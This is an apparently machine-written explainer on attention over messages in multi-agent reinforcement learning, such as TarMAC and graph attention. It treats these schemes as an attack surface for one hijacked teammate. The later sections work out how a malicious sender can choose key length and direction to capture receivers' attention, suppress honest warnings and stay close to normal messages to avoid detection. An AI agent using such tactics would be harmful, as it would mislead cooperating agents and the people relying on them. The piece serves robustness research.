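# Attention over teammates' messages as an attack surface for one malicious sender

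## How agents attend over each other's messages

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In a cooperative team, they all work for the same reward. Usually each agent sees only part of the environment. A simulated car, for example, sees only the few cells of road around it. The team does better if its members can share what they see, and in one common design the agents learn what to share as well as how to act. Each message is then a vector, a list of numbers with no preset meaning. Training adjusts the networks that produce and process these vectors to increase the team's reward.

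*Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) describes one time step of such a team in two stages. First, each agent turns its history of observations and actions into a message. Then each agent picks an action based on that history and the messages it has received. In most teams, every agent is therefore both a sender and a receiver. In a team of twenty, a receiver must combine nineteen incoming messages into one input before it acts, and the rule it uses to combine them determines how much any one teammate can influence it.

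### Averaging

The simplest rule is the mean. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, used it in a model they named CommNet. Write $h_i$ for the hidden state of agent $i$, the internal vector in which its network summarises what it has seen. In a team of $N$ agents, agent $j$ receives

$$c_j = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq j} h_i$$

and feeds $c_j$ into its own network alongside $h_j$. Every operation here is differentiable, so the training signal can run backwards from a receiver's action, through the message, into the sender's network. That is how a sender learns what is worth sending.

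One of the tests used for CommNet, the traffic junction, became a standard benchmark. Cars enter a crossing on a 14×14 grid and can only accelerate or brake. Each car sees a 3×3 patch around itself but can message every other car. An episode fails if any two cars collide. With LSTM controllers (a kind of network with memory), CommNet failed in 1.6% of episodes, compared with 9.4% for the same controllers without communication. Communication helped much less on a harder map with four connected junctions and up to twenty cars, where the failure rate was 22.5% with it and 26.9% without it, and results varied by about six points between training runs.

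Averaging gives every teammate's message the same weight, whether the sender has just spotted an oncoming car or is sitting on an empty road. A sender can change its influence only through the size of the numbers it sends. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that their trained cars mostly sent vectors close to zero, and suggested this might be because the cars share a channel: "if everyone talks at the same time, no-one can understand."

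### Keys, queries and values

*TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2019) replaced the mean with a weighted sum in which each receiver has its own weights. This weighting is a form of attention, the main mechanism in transformer language models. Attention has since become the usual choice for learned agent communication. Canesse and colleagues call it the standard, and they still compare their system with CommNet and TarMAC. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (September 2026) proposes a new architecture that again weights messages by keys, queries and values.

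In TarMAC each agent updates its hidden state at every time step from its local observation and from the combined messages of the step before. From the hidden state it chooses an action and produces a message with two parts,

$$m_i = [\,k_i,\; v_i\,].$$

The value $v_i$ carries the content and has 32 numbers in most of the experiments. The key $k_i$, which Das and colleagues call a signature, has 16 numbers and lets receivers judge whether the content concerns them. Every agent receives the whole message one time step later.

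Receiver $j$ meanwhile computes a query $q_j$ from its own hidden state. The query has the same length as a key, $d_k = 16$, and expresses what the receiver is looking for. Comparing the query with each key gives a score:

$$s_{ji} = \frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when query and key point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. The sum tends to vary more when the vectors have more entries. Dividing it by the square root of the key dimension (here 4) offsets this and keeps typical scores in a range where the next step responds gradually.

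That next step is the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{e^{s_{ji}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} e^{s_{jl}}}, \qquad c_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_{ji}\, v_i$$

The weights are positive and sum to one, and $c_j$ is the only thing from its teammates' messages that reaches the receiver's network. If four messages get scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has a weight of 0.48 and the others about 0.17 each, whereas averaging would give each message 0.25. If the first score rises to 2, its weight rises to 0.71 and the others fall to just under 0.10 each. Adding the same amount to all four scores would not change the weights, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Since the weights sum to one, a message's weight can increase only if the total weight of the others decreases.

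The sum runs over all $N$ agents, including the receiver, so an agent can attend to its own message. Das and colleagues found that this helped. They give the example of an agent that has reached its goal and only has to stay there. It needs nothing from its teammates, though its messages still help them.

TarMAC can also run more than one round of messages before the agents act. After the first round, each agent merges $c_j$ with its hidden state, computes a new key, query and value from the result, and repeats the exchange.

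Normalising the weights so that they sum to one can hurt performance. Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) found in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that TarMAC performed poorly or failed to train in some of their experiments. They got better results by passing each score through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, so each message is weighted independently.

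### An agent looking for blue

The mechanism is easiest to follow in SHAPES, a test in which four agents move around an image of coloured shapes. Each agent has a target to find and sees its own coordinates and a 5×5 patch of the image. The reward at every step is the fraction of the team standing on their targets, so an agent can raise the reward by helping a teammate as well as by finding its own target.

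In the episode that Das and colleagues illustrate, agents 1 and 2 are looking for red, agent 3 for green and agent 4 for blue. At step 6, agent 2 passes over blue, which it doesn't need. Agent 4 starts attending to agent 2's messages, and by step 21 it is standing on blue. Das and colleagues suggest that agent 2's key likely encoded the colour it was seeing and agent 4's query the colour it wanted, so the two matched, and that agent 2's value likely held the coordinates. This is an interpretation, since nobody labelled these vectors, but the rest of the episode fits it. Agents 1 and 2 attend to agent 4 just after it has crossed a red patch, then switch to agent 1 once it has found red. At the end, all four are on their goals and attend mainly to their own messages.

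A key in TarMAC describes the kind of receiver a message is for, such as agents that want blue or cars on the west-to-east road. Any receiver whose query matches the key will attend to the message, so agent 2 could reach agent 4 without addressing it by name.

### What targeting gained in 2019

Das and colleagues compared TarMAC with teams that did not communicate and with teams that averaged their messages. The averaging system was CommNet in the traffic junction task, and TarMAC without attention in SHAPES and in House3D, a set of simulated 3D houses where four agents had to find a fireplace.

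| Task (success rate, %) | No communication | Averaging | TarMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPES, 30×30, all seek red | 95.3 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| SHAPES, 50×50, all seek red | 83.6 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| SHAPES, 50×50, seeking red, red, green, blue | 69.1 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| Traffic junction, easy, one round | 84.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Traffic junction, hard, one round | 74.1 | 78.9 | 84.6 |
| House3D, find the fireplace | 62.1 | 64.3 | 68.9 |

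When all four agents have the same goal, attention adds nothing, as expected, since a message useful to one is useful to all. It helps when their goals differ, but the gains from a single round are modest, between three and six points. These gains are based on averages over five training runs, with standard errors of one to three and a half points. The 3.4-point gain in SHAPES is about as large as its uncertainty.

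In the 2019 results, a second round of messages raised success on the hard traffic junction by about 12 points to 97.1%, some 18 points above CommNet. Das and colleagues do not break CommNet's score down by rounds, so it is hard to say how much of the 18-point gap is due to attention. A predator-prey task gives a cleaner comparison. There they took IC3Net, which averages messages but lets each agent decide whether to send one, and replaced only the averaging with attention. With ten predators on a 20×20 grid, the average hunt shortened from 52.4 steps to 41.7.

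Later reruns support the same conclusion, though the absolute figures vary a great deal. *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) reports a success rate of 89.24% for TarMAC on a hard traffic junction, against 48.10% without communication and 40.47% for IC3Net. CommNet scored 78.9% on the hard version in Das and colleagues' paper but 6.5% in *Multi-Agent Game Abstraction via Graph Attention Neural Network* (2019). Success rates from different papers are not comparable here, even when the benchmark has the same name. Within each paper that tests both, attention outperforms averaging.

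### Two parties set the weight

In TarMAC, the attention weight on a message depends on both a query from the receiver and a key from the sender. Das and colleagues present this as a strength because the sender has access to its own latest observation, so it is well placed to signal which agents the message might concern. The receiver has no other indication of a message's relevance before weighting it, because the score does not depend on the value vector.

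Training makes the keys trustworthy. All agents in these experiments run copies of one network and learn from a cooperative reward. During training, a critic, which is a separate network that sees every agent's hidden state and action, helps work out which choices increased the reward. No part of the objective supervises the attention weights or checks a key against the facts. This is unnecessary while all agents cooperate, because a key that draws attention to a useless value lowers the team's reward, and training pushes the shared network away from producing such keys. CommNet also relies on full cooperation, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues call a "simplifying assumption". At run time there is no critic and the receiver only computes the dot product, so a sender with other aims could lie about its relevance.

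Das and colleagues considered opponents mainly as eavesdroppers. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a little of each agent's state leaks to every receiver, even when the agent needs to hide it. For competitive settings they therefore recommend IC3Net's gate, which lets an agent stay silent but does not protect it from the messages a malicious sender chooses to send.

### Graph attention and hard selection

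*Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (2026) describes two uses of attention in this literature. Attention can weight the messages an agent receives, as in TarMAC, or determine which agents communicate with each other.

Graph attention comes from outside multi-agent learning. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, designed it for data such as citation networks, where each node should learn from its neighbours. In a team the nodes are agents and the edges are communication links. The score for a link from sender $i$ to receiver $j$ is

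$$e_{ji} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a^{\top}[\,W h_j \,\|\, W h_i\,]\big),$$

where $W$ and $a$ are learned, $\|$ joins two vectors end to end, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones. A softmax over the neighbours follows, and then a weighted sum, much as before. There is no separate key. The sender's feature vector $h_i$ determines its score and also supplies the content.

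Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) proved in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* that this formula makes all receivers rank the senders in the same order, which they call static attention. The expression inside the brackets is the sum of a term that depends only on the receiver and a term that depends only on the sender. A receiver's term is the same for every sender, so it cannot change their order. Their fix, GATv2, applies $a$ after the LeakyReLU instead of before it, which lets different receivers rank the senders differently. TarMAC's dot product already allows this, since two queries can rank the same keys in opposite orders.

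Zhai, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *Diversifying Message Aggregation in Multi-Agent Communication via Normalized Tensor Nuclear Norm Regularization* that under graph attention, many agents pay undue attention to a few "core" teammates. GATv2 does not fully fix this, because agents with similar observations still weight messages alike. They added a training term that rewards varied weights. On a hard traffic junction task, success rose from 77% to 91% at the best setting of the new term, and by less at nearly all the other settings. All the agents were honest, and the damage came purely from too many of them attending to the same sender.

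Hard selection chooses which agents' messages get through instead of blending them. *Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2019) introduces SchedNet, which is built for teams that share one radio channel. Each agent computes a single priority number from its own observation. Under the Top(k) rule, the $k$ agents with the highest numbers broadcast to everyone and the rest stay silent for that step. Receivers have no query and don't influence which agents are chosen.

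Kim and colleagues tested this with four predators hunting one prey, where agent 1 could see a 5×5 area and the other three only 3×3. With one speaker allowed per step, learned priorities beat turn-taking by 43%, and by 32% in a navigation task. In a sample of 25 steps from the hunt, agent 1 spoke 14 times and its teammates three or four times each. Each agent produced its own priority, which averaged 0.74 for agent 1 and about 0.26 for the others.

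## What a malicious teammate controls

Suppose that an adversary takes over one car in the traffic junction after training has finished. The car, agent $m$, keeps its place in the team and its access to the channel. At every time step it can now send any key $k_m$ and any value $v_m$ that the channel accepts, and receiver $j$ takes in

$$c_j = \alpha_{jm}\,v_m + \sum_{i \neq m} \alpha_{ji}\,v_i .$$

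The malicious sender chooses its value $v_m$ directly and influences $\alpha_{jm}$ through its key $k_m$. It cannot change the keys and values that honest teammates send, the queries that receivers compute, or other agents' network weights. However, it can influence later messages and queries, because the messages a receiver takes in affect its hidden state.

Encryption does not stop this attacker. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) points out that someone who hacks an agent can alter its messages before they are sent, and a secure channel will then deliver the altered messages intact. Receivers also don't know which teammate to distrust. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) describes such agents as "anonymous", because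 they can be identified only by their messages, and "unknown", because the team had no chance to train against them.

A single malicious sender is a modest assumption. Sun and colleagues let their attacker rewrite fewer than half of a victim's incoming messages, which in a team of twenty means up to nine of the nineteen.

### Other ways to harm a team

Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on trained agents, list five routes: changing an agent's actions, changing its observations, altering messages between agents, sending malicious messages, and steering the environment into situations that the victim handles badly. A malicious teammate attacks by sending malicious messages. They expect this to be easier to carry out than intercepting messages, and also easier to defend against, because the messages don't come from a trusted source. Defense is not easier against a hijacked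 teammate, however, because receivers already trust it.

In Standen, Kim and Szabo's *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026), the attacker intercepts messages on their way to one victim and alters a chosen number of them. Against attention, such an attacker could inflate a key of its own and, unlike a malicious teammate, also shrink honest senders' keys. But if it rewrites just one sender's message, the victim's softmax gives the same result as if that sender had turned malicious. Experiments on interception are therefore still useful evidence when the attacker alters only one message and can change both of its parts freely. The literature doesn't always distinguish interceptors from malicious teammates. The 2023 survey files the attack in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) under altered messages, although that paper describes an agent that the attacker has taken over.

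Tampering with sensors gives an adversary less control over the message. The attacker in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can only make bounded changes to what the compromised agents observe. In a communicating team, an agent attacked this way would still run its trained network, so its key would be one that the network produces for some observation. The same limit applies when a sensor breaks by accident. Sun and colleagues note that accidental errors are no worse than attacks. This follows from defining the attacker as free to send any message, since that includes any message a broken sensor would cause.

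An agent can also do harm without sending anything false, for instance by stopping in the middle of a junction. *BARD-MARL* (2026), which looks for compromised traffic-light controllers, corrupts their observations, their actions or both. Sun and colleagues argue that bad actions are easier to notice because the agent that performs them earns less reward. Bad actions also make results hard to interpret, since the crash rate of a car that both lies and drives badly doesn't show how much of the damage went through attention. Xue and colleagues avoid this problem by having the captured agent keep acting as it was trained to.

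### What the message format allows

In TarMAC, each agent broadcasts one message to everyone, so the malicious sender must use the same key for all its teammates. If two receivers' queries point in opposite directions, any key that raises the sender's score with one lowers it with the other. Sun and colleagues instead assume a separate message for each receiver, so the sender could fit a key to each query.

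Research on fault-tolerant computing suggests how much it can matter whether a sender can tell different receivers different things. *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya, 2019) studies networks whose nodes must agree on a yes-or-no value while up to $f$ of them behave arbitrarily. If faulty nodes can tell different neighbours different things, agreement takes at least $3f+1$ nodes. If every neighbour hears the same transmission, $2f+1$ are enough in a fully connected network. With one faulty node, that is four nodes versus three. The lower threshold depends on a protocol in which nodes compare what they heard. An attention layer makes no such comparison, so these thresholds don't carry over to TarMAC. Broadcasting also helps the attacker by reaching every agent at once. Standen and colleagues expected a malicious broadcast to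 be highly effective for this reason, though neither of the two studies of malicious messages in their survey had tested one.

Another choice is whether the sender supplies the key and value separately. In TarMAC it does, and it can set each without regard to the other. In transformer-style designs the sender supplies a single vector $x_m$, and the receiver computes both parts from it:

$$k_m = W_K x_m, \qquad v_m = W_V x_m .$$

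Computing the key and value from the same vector $x_m$ can limit which combinations a sender can produce, depending on the vector's size. In TarMAC, a key and value together contain 48 numbers. If $x_m$ has fewer than 48 entries, the sender can't produce most combinations, and a key that draws attention may come with a value the attacker doesn't want. If $x_m$ has 48 or more entries and the stacked matrices have full rank, a sender that knows the matrices can solve for any combination.

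The channel may also limit the values a sender can transmit. Das and colleagues define a key as a vector of real numbers, which leaves its magnitude unbounded. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) likewise sets no bound on how far its attacker can change a message. By contrast, in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) protect a system in which an agent sends its action and a set of categorical variables. The message becomes one token in a transformer. Because the sender can choose only from a finite list of legal messages, its attention score with any given query has a maximum.

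Range limits matter for averaging too. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves according to the average of the GPS coordinates its teammates send. An attacker can shift that average anywhere by reporting an extreme position. A fair comparison between attention and averaging must therefore limit values to the same range in both.

### The need to look normal

A channel limit binds every sender, whereas the need to look normal binds only an attacker that expects someone to be checking. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen and colleagues say that the risk of detection depends on how much the attacker changes a message, how often it attacks and how many messages it changes at each step. Xue and colleagues build a similar concern into their attacker's training objective, which subtracts a penalty proportional to

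$$\lVert m^{\text{out}} - m^{\text{adv}} \rVert^2 ,$$

the squared distance between the message the agent would honestly have sent and the one it does send. A heavier penalty keeps the malicious message closer to the honest one. Applied to TarMAC, it would discourage a key many times longer than usual, though it would still allow a key of ordinary length that points in a better direction.

It is doubtful how much the need to look normal limits an attacker in practice, since it matters only if a detector is in place. Hu and colleagues observe that learned messages are opaque, which gives a receiver little basis for telling a forged message from a real one. The 2023 survey likewise notes that if no human can read the messages, an attacker may be able to replace them completely.

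### What the sender knows

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish four types of uncooperative agent by what the agent knows about the team and its defences. The last column of the table applies their scheme to attention keys.

| Level | What the sender knows | The key it would send |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Irrelevant, since it pursues no goal | Arbitrary, and attractive only by accident |
| Naive | How honest agents encode messages, combine normal ones and act | The one that serves its aim best, however odd it looks |
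| Cautious | The same, and that a detector may exist | The best one within the range of honest keys |
| Omniscient | The same, and exactly how the detector works | The best one that gets past that detector |

Computer security has a more general scale of attacker knowledge, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines for machine learning. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data, and may also know the defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, though it may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the trained weights.

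The two scales measure partly different things. Even Mitchell and colleagues' naive agent knows the honest agents' networks, so the steps from naive to omniscient concern only defences. An attacker can also learn by trial and error without knowing the networks. Xue and colleagues' attacker does this by using falls in the team's reward to find harmful messages. Xue and colleagues chose this black-box setting because they consider white-box attacks too idealistic for many real situations.

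That judgment looks less secure for TarMAC, whose agents all run copies of one network. An adversary that can read the weights of the car it has captured also has the weights every other car uses to compute its queries. The adversary receives the honest cars' keys one step late, but it doesn't have the other cars' hidden states, which depend on what those cars have seen, and TarMAC agents never transmit their queries. The realistic insider is therefore in a strong grey-box position, because it knows exactly how a query is computed but has to estimate the query itself. An adversary that controls only the car's radio would know much less.

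### Relevance is not reliability

Das and colleagues write that receivers use the key "to gauge the relevance of the message", and *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the mechanism in the same terms. A message is relevant if, assuming it is true, it affects what the receiver should do next, while it is reliable if it is likely to be true. "A car is coming from your left" is highly relevant to a driver about to enter a crossing, even if no car is coming.

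The sender indicates its own relevance through the key, and the score $q_j \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}$ doesn't check the key against what the sender saw, what other agents report about the same stretch of road, or whether the sender's earlier messages were right. The score also doesn't depend on the value, so a malicious car could send the key that honest cars use for oncoming traffic with the value they use for a clear road, and its message would get the same weight as an honest warning.

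The receiver's query still determines which statements attract its attention, but the sender only has to claim to be relevant to that query. Any check on whether the claim is true has to come from elsewhere, such as the receiver's own observation after it combines the messages.

Mitchell and colleagues weight messages by reliability. Their agents know one another's relative positions, and agents close together should be seeing related things. The receiver considers whether each message is true, a plausible lie that describes a scene the sender could have met elsewhere, or an implausible lie that fits no likely scene. The weight is the estimated probability that the sender is truthful, so to get a high weight, a sender has to send something that agrees with what its neighbours report. This weight doesn't measure relevance, so an accurate report of an empty road can get a high weight from a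 driver who has no use for it.

### Borderline cases

An agent in SHAPES might have a faulty camera that shows red as blue. It honestly advertises blue, and a teammate looking for blue attends to it and ends up on the wrong square. The message was relevant but unreliable, and attention made the error worse by directing it to the agent most likely to act on it. The sender is still an honest teammate, because it follows its trained policy. Mitchell and colleagues likewise count an agent as cooperative if it uses the team's shared functions for encoding, combining and acting. Their filter wouldn't need to distinguish the faulty agent from a liar, because it models a liar as an agent that faithfully encodes an imaginary observation. The important difference for the attention weight is that the honest agent didn't choose its key.

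What a teammate controls is a more useful test than its motive. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) trained a cooperative team, froze it, and replaced one member with an agent that optimized only for its own reward. When the agents competed for limited rewards, the new agent learned to manipulate the others through its messages, though nobody had told it to harm the team. No adversary directs this agent, so it isn't strictly a malicious sender, but it has the same freedom over its messages, and any limit on what a malicious sender can do with them applies to it too.

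In the last case, a malicious car reports its true position on an empty road but attaches a key designed to draw as much attention as possible. Because the value is true, a filter that tested only values would let the message through. The car is still malicious because it chose its key to gain weight, and under a softmax that weight comes from its teammates, one of which may be reporting an imminent collision. Mitchell and colleagues consider a team robust to an agent if that agent's messages don't make the others perform worse, so their standard covers this case. With averaging, the report would have a weight of $1/N$ whatever its key.

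## How one key wins most of the attention weight

A malicious sender's weight with receiver $j$ depends on just two numbers. One is its own score, $s = q_j \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}$. The other combines the scores of everyone else's messages:

$$L = \ln \sum_{i \neq m} e^{s_{ji}}$$

Since $e^{L}$ is the rest of the softmax's denominator, the weight is

$$\alpha_{jm} = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + e^{L}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{L - s}} .$$

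When $s$ equals $L$, the sender has half the weight. When $s$ is higher, the sender has captured the receiver, meaning it holds more than half. Rearranging gives $\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} = s - L$, so each point of score multiplies the sender's odds by $e$, about 2.7. A sender scoring two points above $L$ has 88% of the weight, and one scoring two points below has 12%.

The malicious key doesn't change the honest senders' scores, so their attention weights all shrink by the same fraction and stay in proportion to one another. This loss is called suppression. An urgent warning loses the same fraction of its weight as an idle report.

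One key commonly takes most of the weight in trained attention, even without an attacker. Language models have "attention sinks", tokens that draw much of the attention whatever the text is about. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, measured the log-odds $s - L$ of the strongest key in the later layers of several language models. In the models they compared most closely, the medians ranged from 0.24 to 2.36, equivalent to weights of 56% to 91%.

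### Team size

If $n$ honest messages all have the same score $a$, then $L = a + \ln n$. To win weight $w$, the malicious sender needs a lead over them of

$$s - a = \ln n + \ln\frac{w}{1-w} .$$

| Weight wanted | Lead over 9 honest messages | Over 99 | Over 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| 99% | 6.8 | 9.2 | 11.5 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of team size, so going from ten agents to a hundred adds 2.4 points. Under averaging, the same growth cuts one sender's share from 10% to 1%, whatever key it chooses.

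A key that wins 90% of the attention weight in the team of ten wins only 45% in the team of a hundred, but that is still 45 times the average share. This ratio of a sender's weight to $1/N$ is its amplification factor. If the attacker raises the key's score by the extra 2.4 points needed to get back to 90%, the factor is 90 in the large team, compared with 9 in the small one. When messages are averaged, a large team limits the influence of one bad member, but attention can remove most of that protection.

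The equal-score case is also close to the worst case for the attacker. *Sessa* (2026), a paper on a different sequence architecture, proves that a lead of $\ln(n/\delta)$ over the strongest of $n$ rivals gives a weight of at least $1-\delta$, however the other scores vary. For a weight of 90% against 99 rivals, a lead of 6.9 points is therefore enough, slightly more than the 6.8 in the table.

The same arithmetic applies to honest senders, but they can only send the keys their trained network produces. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) trained a small attention model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It focused sharply on the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread towards uniform as they repeatedly doubled the set size. An honest warning may similarly fade when a team grows beyond its training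 size, whereas a malicious sender can lengthen its key to compensate.

### Direction and length

The dot product in the score has three factors:

$$s = \frac{\lVert q_j \rVert \, \lVert k_m \rVert \cos\theta}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between query and key. The attacker controls the key's length and its angle to the query.

TarMAC's keys and queries have 16 entries. If a typical entry is about 1 in size, each vector is about $\sqrt{16} = 4$ long, and the score is $4\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between key and query. Suppose that the nine honest keys in a team of ten are at right angles to a receiver's query, so each scores 0. A malicious key of ordinary length that points exactly along the query scores 4 and receives $e^4/(e^4+9)$, or 86%, of the attention weight. If one honest sender has a relevant message and its key scores 3, the attacker's share falls to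 66%.

| Honest scores | $L$ | Weight of an aligned key, ordinary length | Same key, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0 | 2.2 | 86% | 99.7% |
| One at 3, eight at 0 | 3.3 | 66% | 99% |
| Three at 3, six at 0 | 4.2 | 45% | 98% |
| One at 4, eight at 0 | 4.1 | 47% | 98% |

In the second row, the relevant honest message would have had 69% of the weight if the malicious agent had sent a key scoring 0. The attack cuts that to 24%. In the third row, three relevant messages prevent capture by a key of ordinary length, but not by one twice as long.

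The attacker only needs to know the query approximately. In the first row, capture requires $4\cos\theta > \ln 9$, so any key within about 57 degrees of the query succeeds. This tolerance matters for an insider that knows how teammates compute their queries but has to guess what they have seen. In TarMAC, the insider also has to guess the query one step ahead, because a receiver compares this step's keys with its next query.

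A broken sender that emits random keys is much less likely to capture the receiver. In 16 dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given query, and a random key of ordinary length would capture this receiver about 1% of the time. Doubling the key's length raises the chance to about 14%. No length can raise it above 50%, because half of all directions point away from the query, and a longer key in one of those directions scores lower.

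A key's length therefore multiplies its alignment with the query, which is consistent with observations of attention sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token of a text draws heavy attention even though its key is unusually short, because the angle between that key and the queries is small.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, tested the effects of a key's direction and length separately in four models that handle both images and text. They gave eight randomly chosen image tokens a copy of the text sink's key, and those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention paid to the image. With a random key of the same length, they received at most 9%.

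An attacker has less control over the sharpness of attention than training does. *Sessa* points out that multiplying both queries and keys by $c$ multiplies every score by $c^2$. A malicious sender can lengthen only its own key, so its score grows in proportion to the key's length, but the odds in its favor still grow exponentially. If the key is perfectly aligned with a query of length 4, each extra unit of key length multiplies those odds by 2.7.

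### The receiver's own message

In TarMAC a receiver also attends to its own message, so that message is one of the nine honest ones in the example. The attacker can't alter it, and its score counts towards $L$. The last row of the table could describe a receiver whose own key points in exactly the same direction as its query. A malicious key of ordinary length then gets 47% of the attention weight, just short of capture.

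Self-attention protects a receiver only to the extent that the receiver's own score is high. That score tends to be high for an agent in SHAPES that has already reached its goal. But when a car is about to enter a junction it can't see into, its query may give high scores to reports of traffic. If so, its own key probably scores low, and its own message gives it little protection when it relies most on its teammates.

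The receiver's own message also can't prevent capture if the attacker's key length is unlimited. If that message's score were 6, which is beyond the ordinary range, $L$ would rise to about 6.02. The attacker would then need a key just over one and a half times the ordinary length for capture, and about twice the ordinary length for 90% of the attention weight.

### One key for many receivers

TarMAC's sender broadcasts a single key, which each receiver compares with its own query. If the key is $k_m = c\,u$, with direction $u$ and length $c$, its score with receiver $j$ is $c\,(u \cdot q_j)/\sqrt{d_k}$. As $c$ grows, that receiver's weight on the message tends to one if $u \cdot q_j$ is positive and to zero if it is negative. Even with no limit on key length, the sender can therefore get nearly all of every receiver's weight at once only if some direction has a positive dot product with every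 query.

Such a direction exists exactly when zero lies outside the convex hull of the queries, the set of all their weighted averages. If zero is inside the hull, some non-negative weights $\lambda_j$ that sum to one give $\sum_j \lambda_j q_j = 0$. For any $u$, the same weighted average of the dot products $u \cdot q_j$ is then also zero, so those products can't all be positive. If zero is outside, let $p$ be the point of the hull closest to zero. Every query then satisfies $p \cdot q_j \ge \lVert p \rVert^2 > 0$, so $p$ is such a direction.

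Two opposite queries violate the condition, as do three queries spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane. Capture alone can be easier than the condition implies when honest keys have low scores. If nine honest messages each score −3 with some receiver, $L$ is −0.8, and an all-zero key, which scores 0, takes 69% of that receiver's attention weight.

Because keys and queries have 16 dimensions, an attacker facing up to 16 receivers with linearly independent queries can solve a set of linear equations for a key that produces any scores it chooses. For more than 16 receivers, Wendel's theorem gives the chance that randomly scattered vectors all lie on one side of some plane through zero, in which case a single key direction scores positively with every query. The chance is 99.9% for 19 receivers, as in a team of twenty, 50% for 32, and less than one in a billion for 99. In teams of the size that Das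 and colleagues tested, such a direction will nearly always exist, even if the queries have nothing in common.

How long the malicious key must be to get most of the weight from every receiver depends on the angles between their queries. Suppose that nine receivers have queries of length 4 at right angles to one another, and that all honest scores are zero. The best shared direction has a cosine of $1/3$ with each query, so a key of ordinary length scores 1.33 everywhere and gets 30% of each receiver's weight. This is three times the average share but well short of a majority. To get 86% from all nine, the key must be three times as long as usual. If instead all nine queries lie within 30 degrees of a common direction, a key of ordinary length along that direction gets at least 78% from each. The attacker may need to capture only a few receivers, such as cars approaching the same junction.

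### Why queries may cluster

Agents that share parameters compute their queries with the same function. Suppose that this function is linear, $q_j = W_Q h_j + b_Q$, and let $\bar h$ be the average hidden state of the team. Then

$$q_j = \underbrace{W_Q \bar h + b_Q}_{\text{shared by all}} + \underbrace{W_Q (h_j - \bar h)}_{\text{specific to } j} .$$

If the shared part is longer than every agent's specific part, all the queries have a positive dot product with the shared part, and a key in that direction can win most of the attention weight from every query. Agents with separate parameters have no built-in shared part. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) notes that sharing parameters speeds up learning but gives the agents less chance to develop different behaviour. Among the systems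 it reviews, HetGPPO trains separate parameters for each agent, and HetNet learns separate attention weights for different classes of agent.

Transformers provide some evidence that training enlarges the shared part. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tracks the average query and the average key during the training of a BERT language model. Both averages drifted along a common line as attention became sharper. They moved in the same direction in some heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) and in opposite directions in others. Each head has 64 dimensions, so such alignment is very unlikely to arise by chance.

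The opposite-direction case is more dangerous for a receiver. Honest keys then point away from the queries and score low, so $L$ is low too, and a key on the queries' side has little competition. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) tested an artificial version of this case built from random inputs. The attacker could change one input and succeeded if at least 95% of queries gave its key at least 99% of their attention weight. The further the inputs' average was from zero, the more the queries and keys separated into two clusters, and the smaller the change the attacker needed. Larger weights and more dimensions also helped the attacker. When queries and keys are intermingled, moving a key towards some queries moves it away from others.

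In trained language models, some keys score high with nearly every query. *KeyDiff* (Park, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found that keys unlike the others tend to receive high attention regardless of the query, and used this to choose which tokens to keep when memory is limited. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) attributes attention sinks to a nearly constant key that aligns with the region a head's queries occupy, so it scores far above the other keys across very different inputs.

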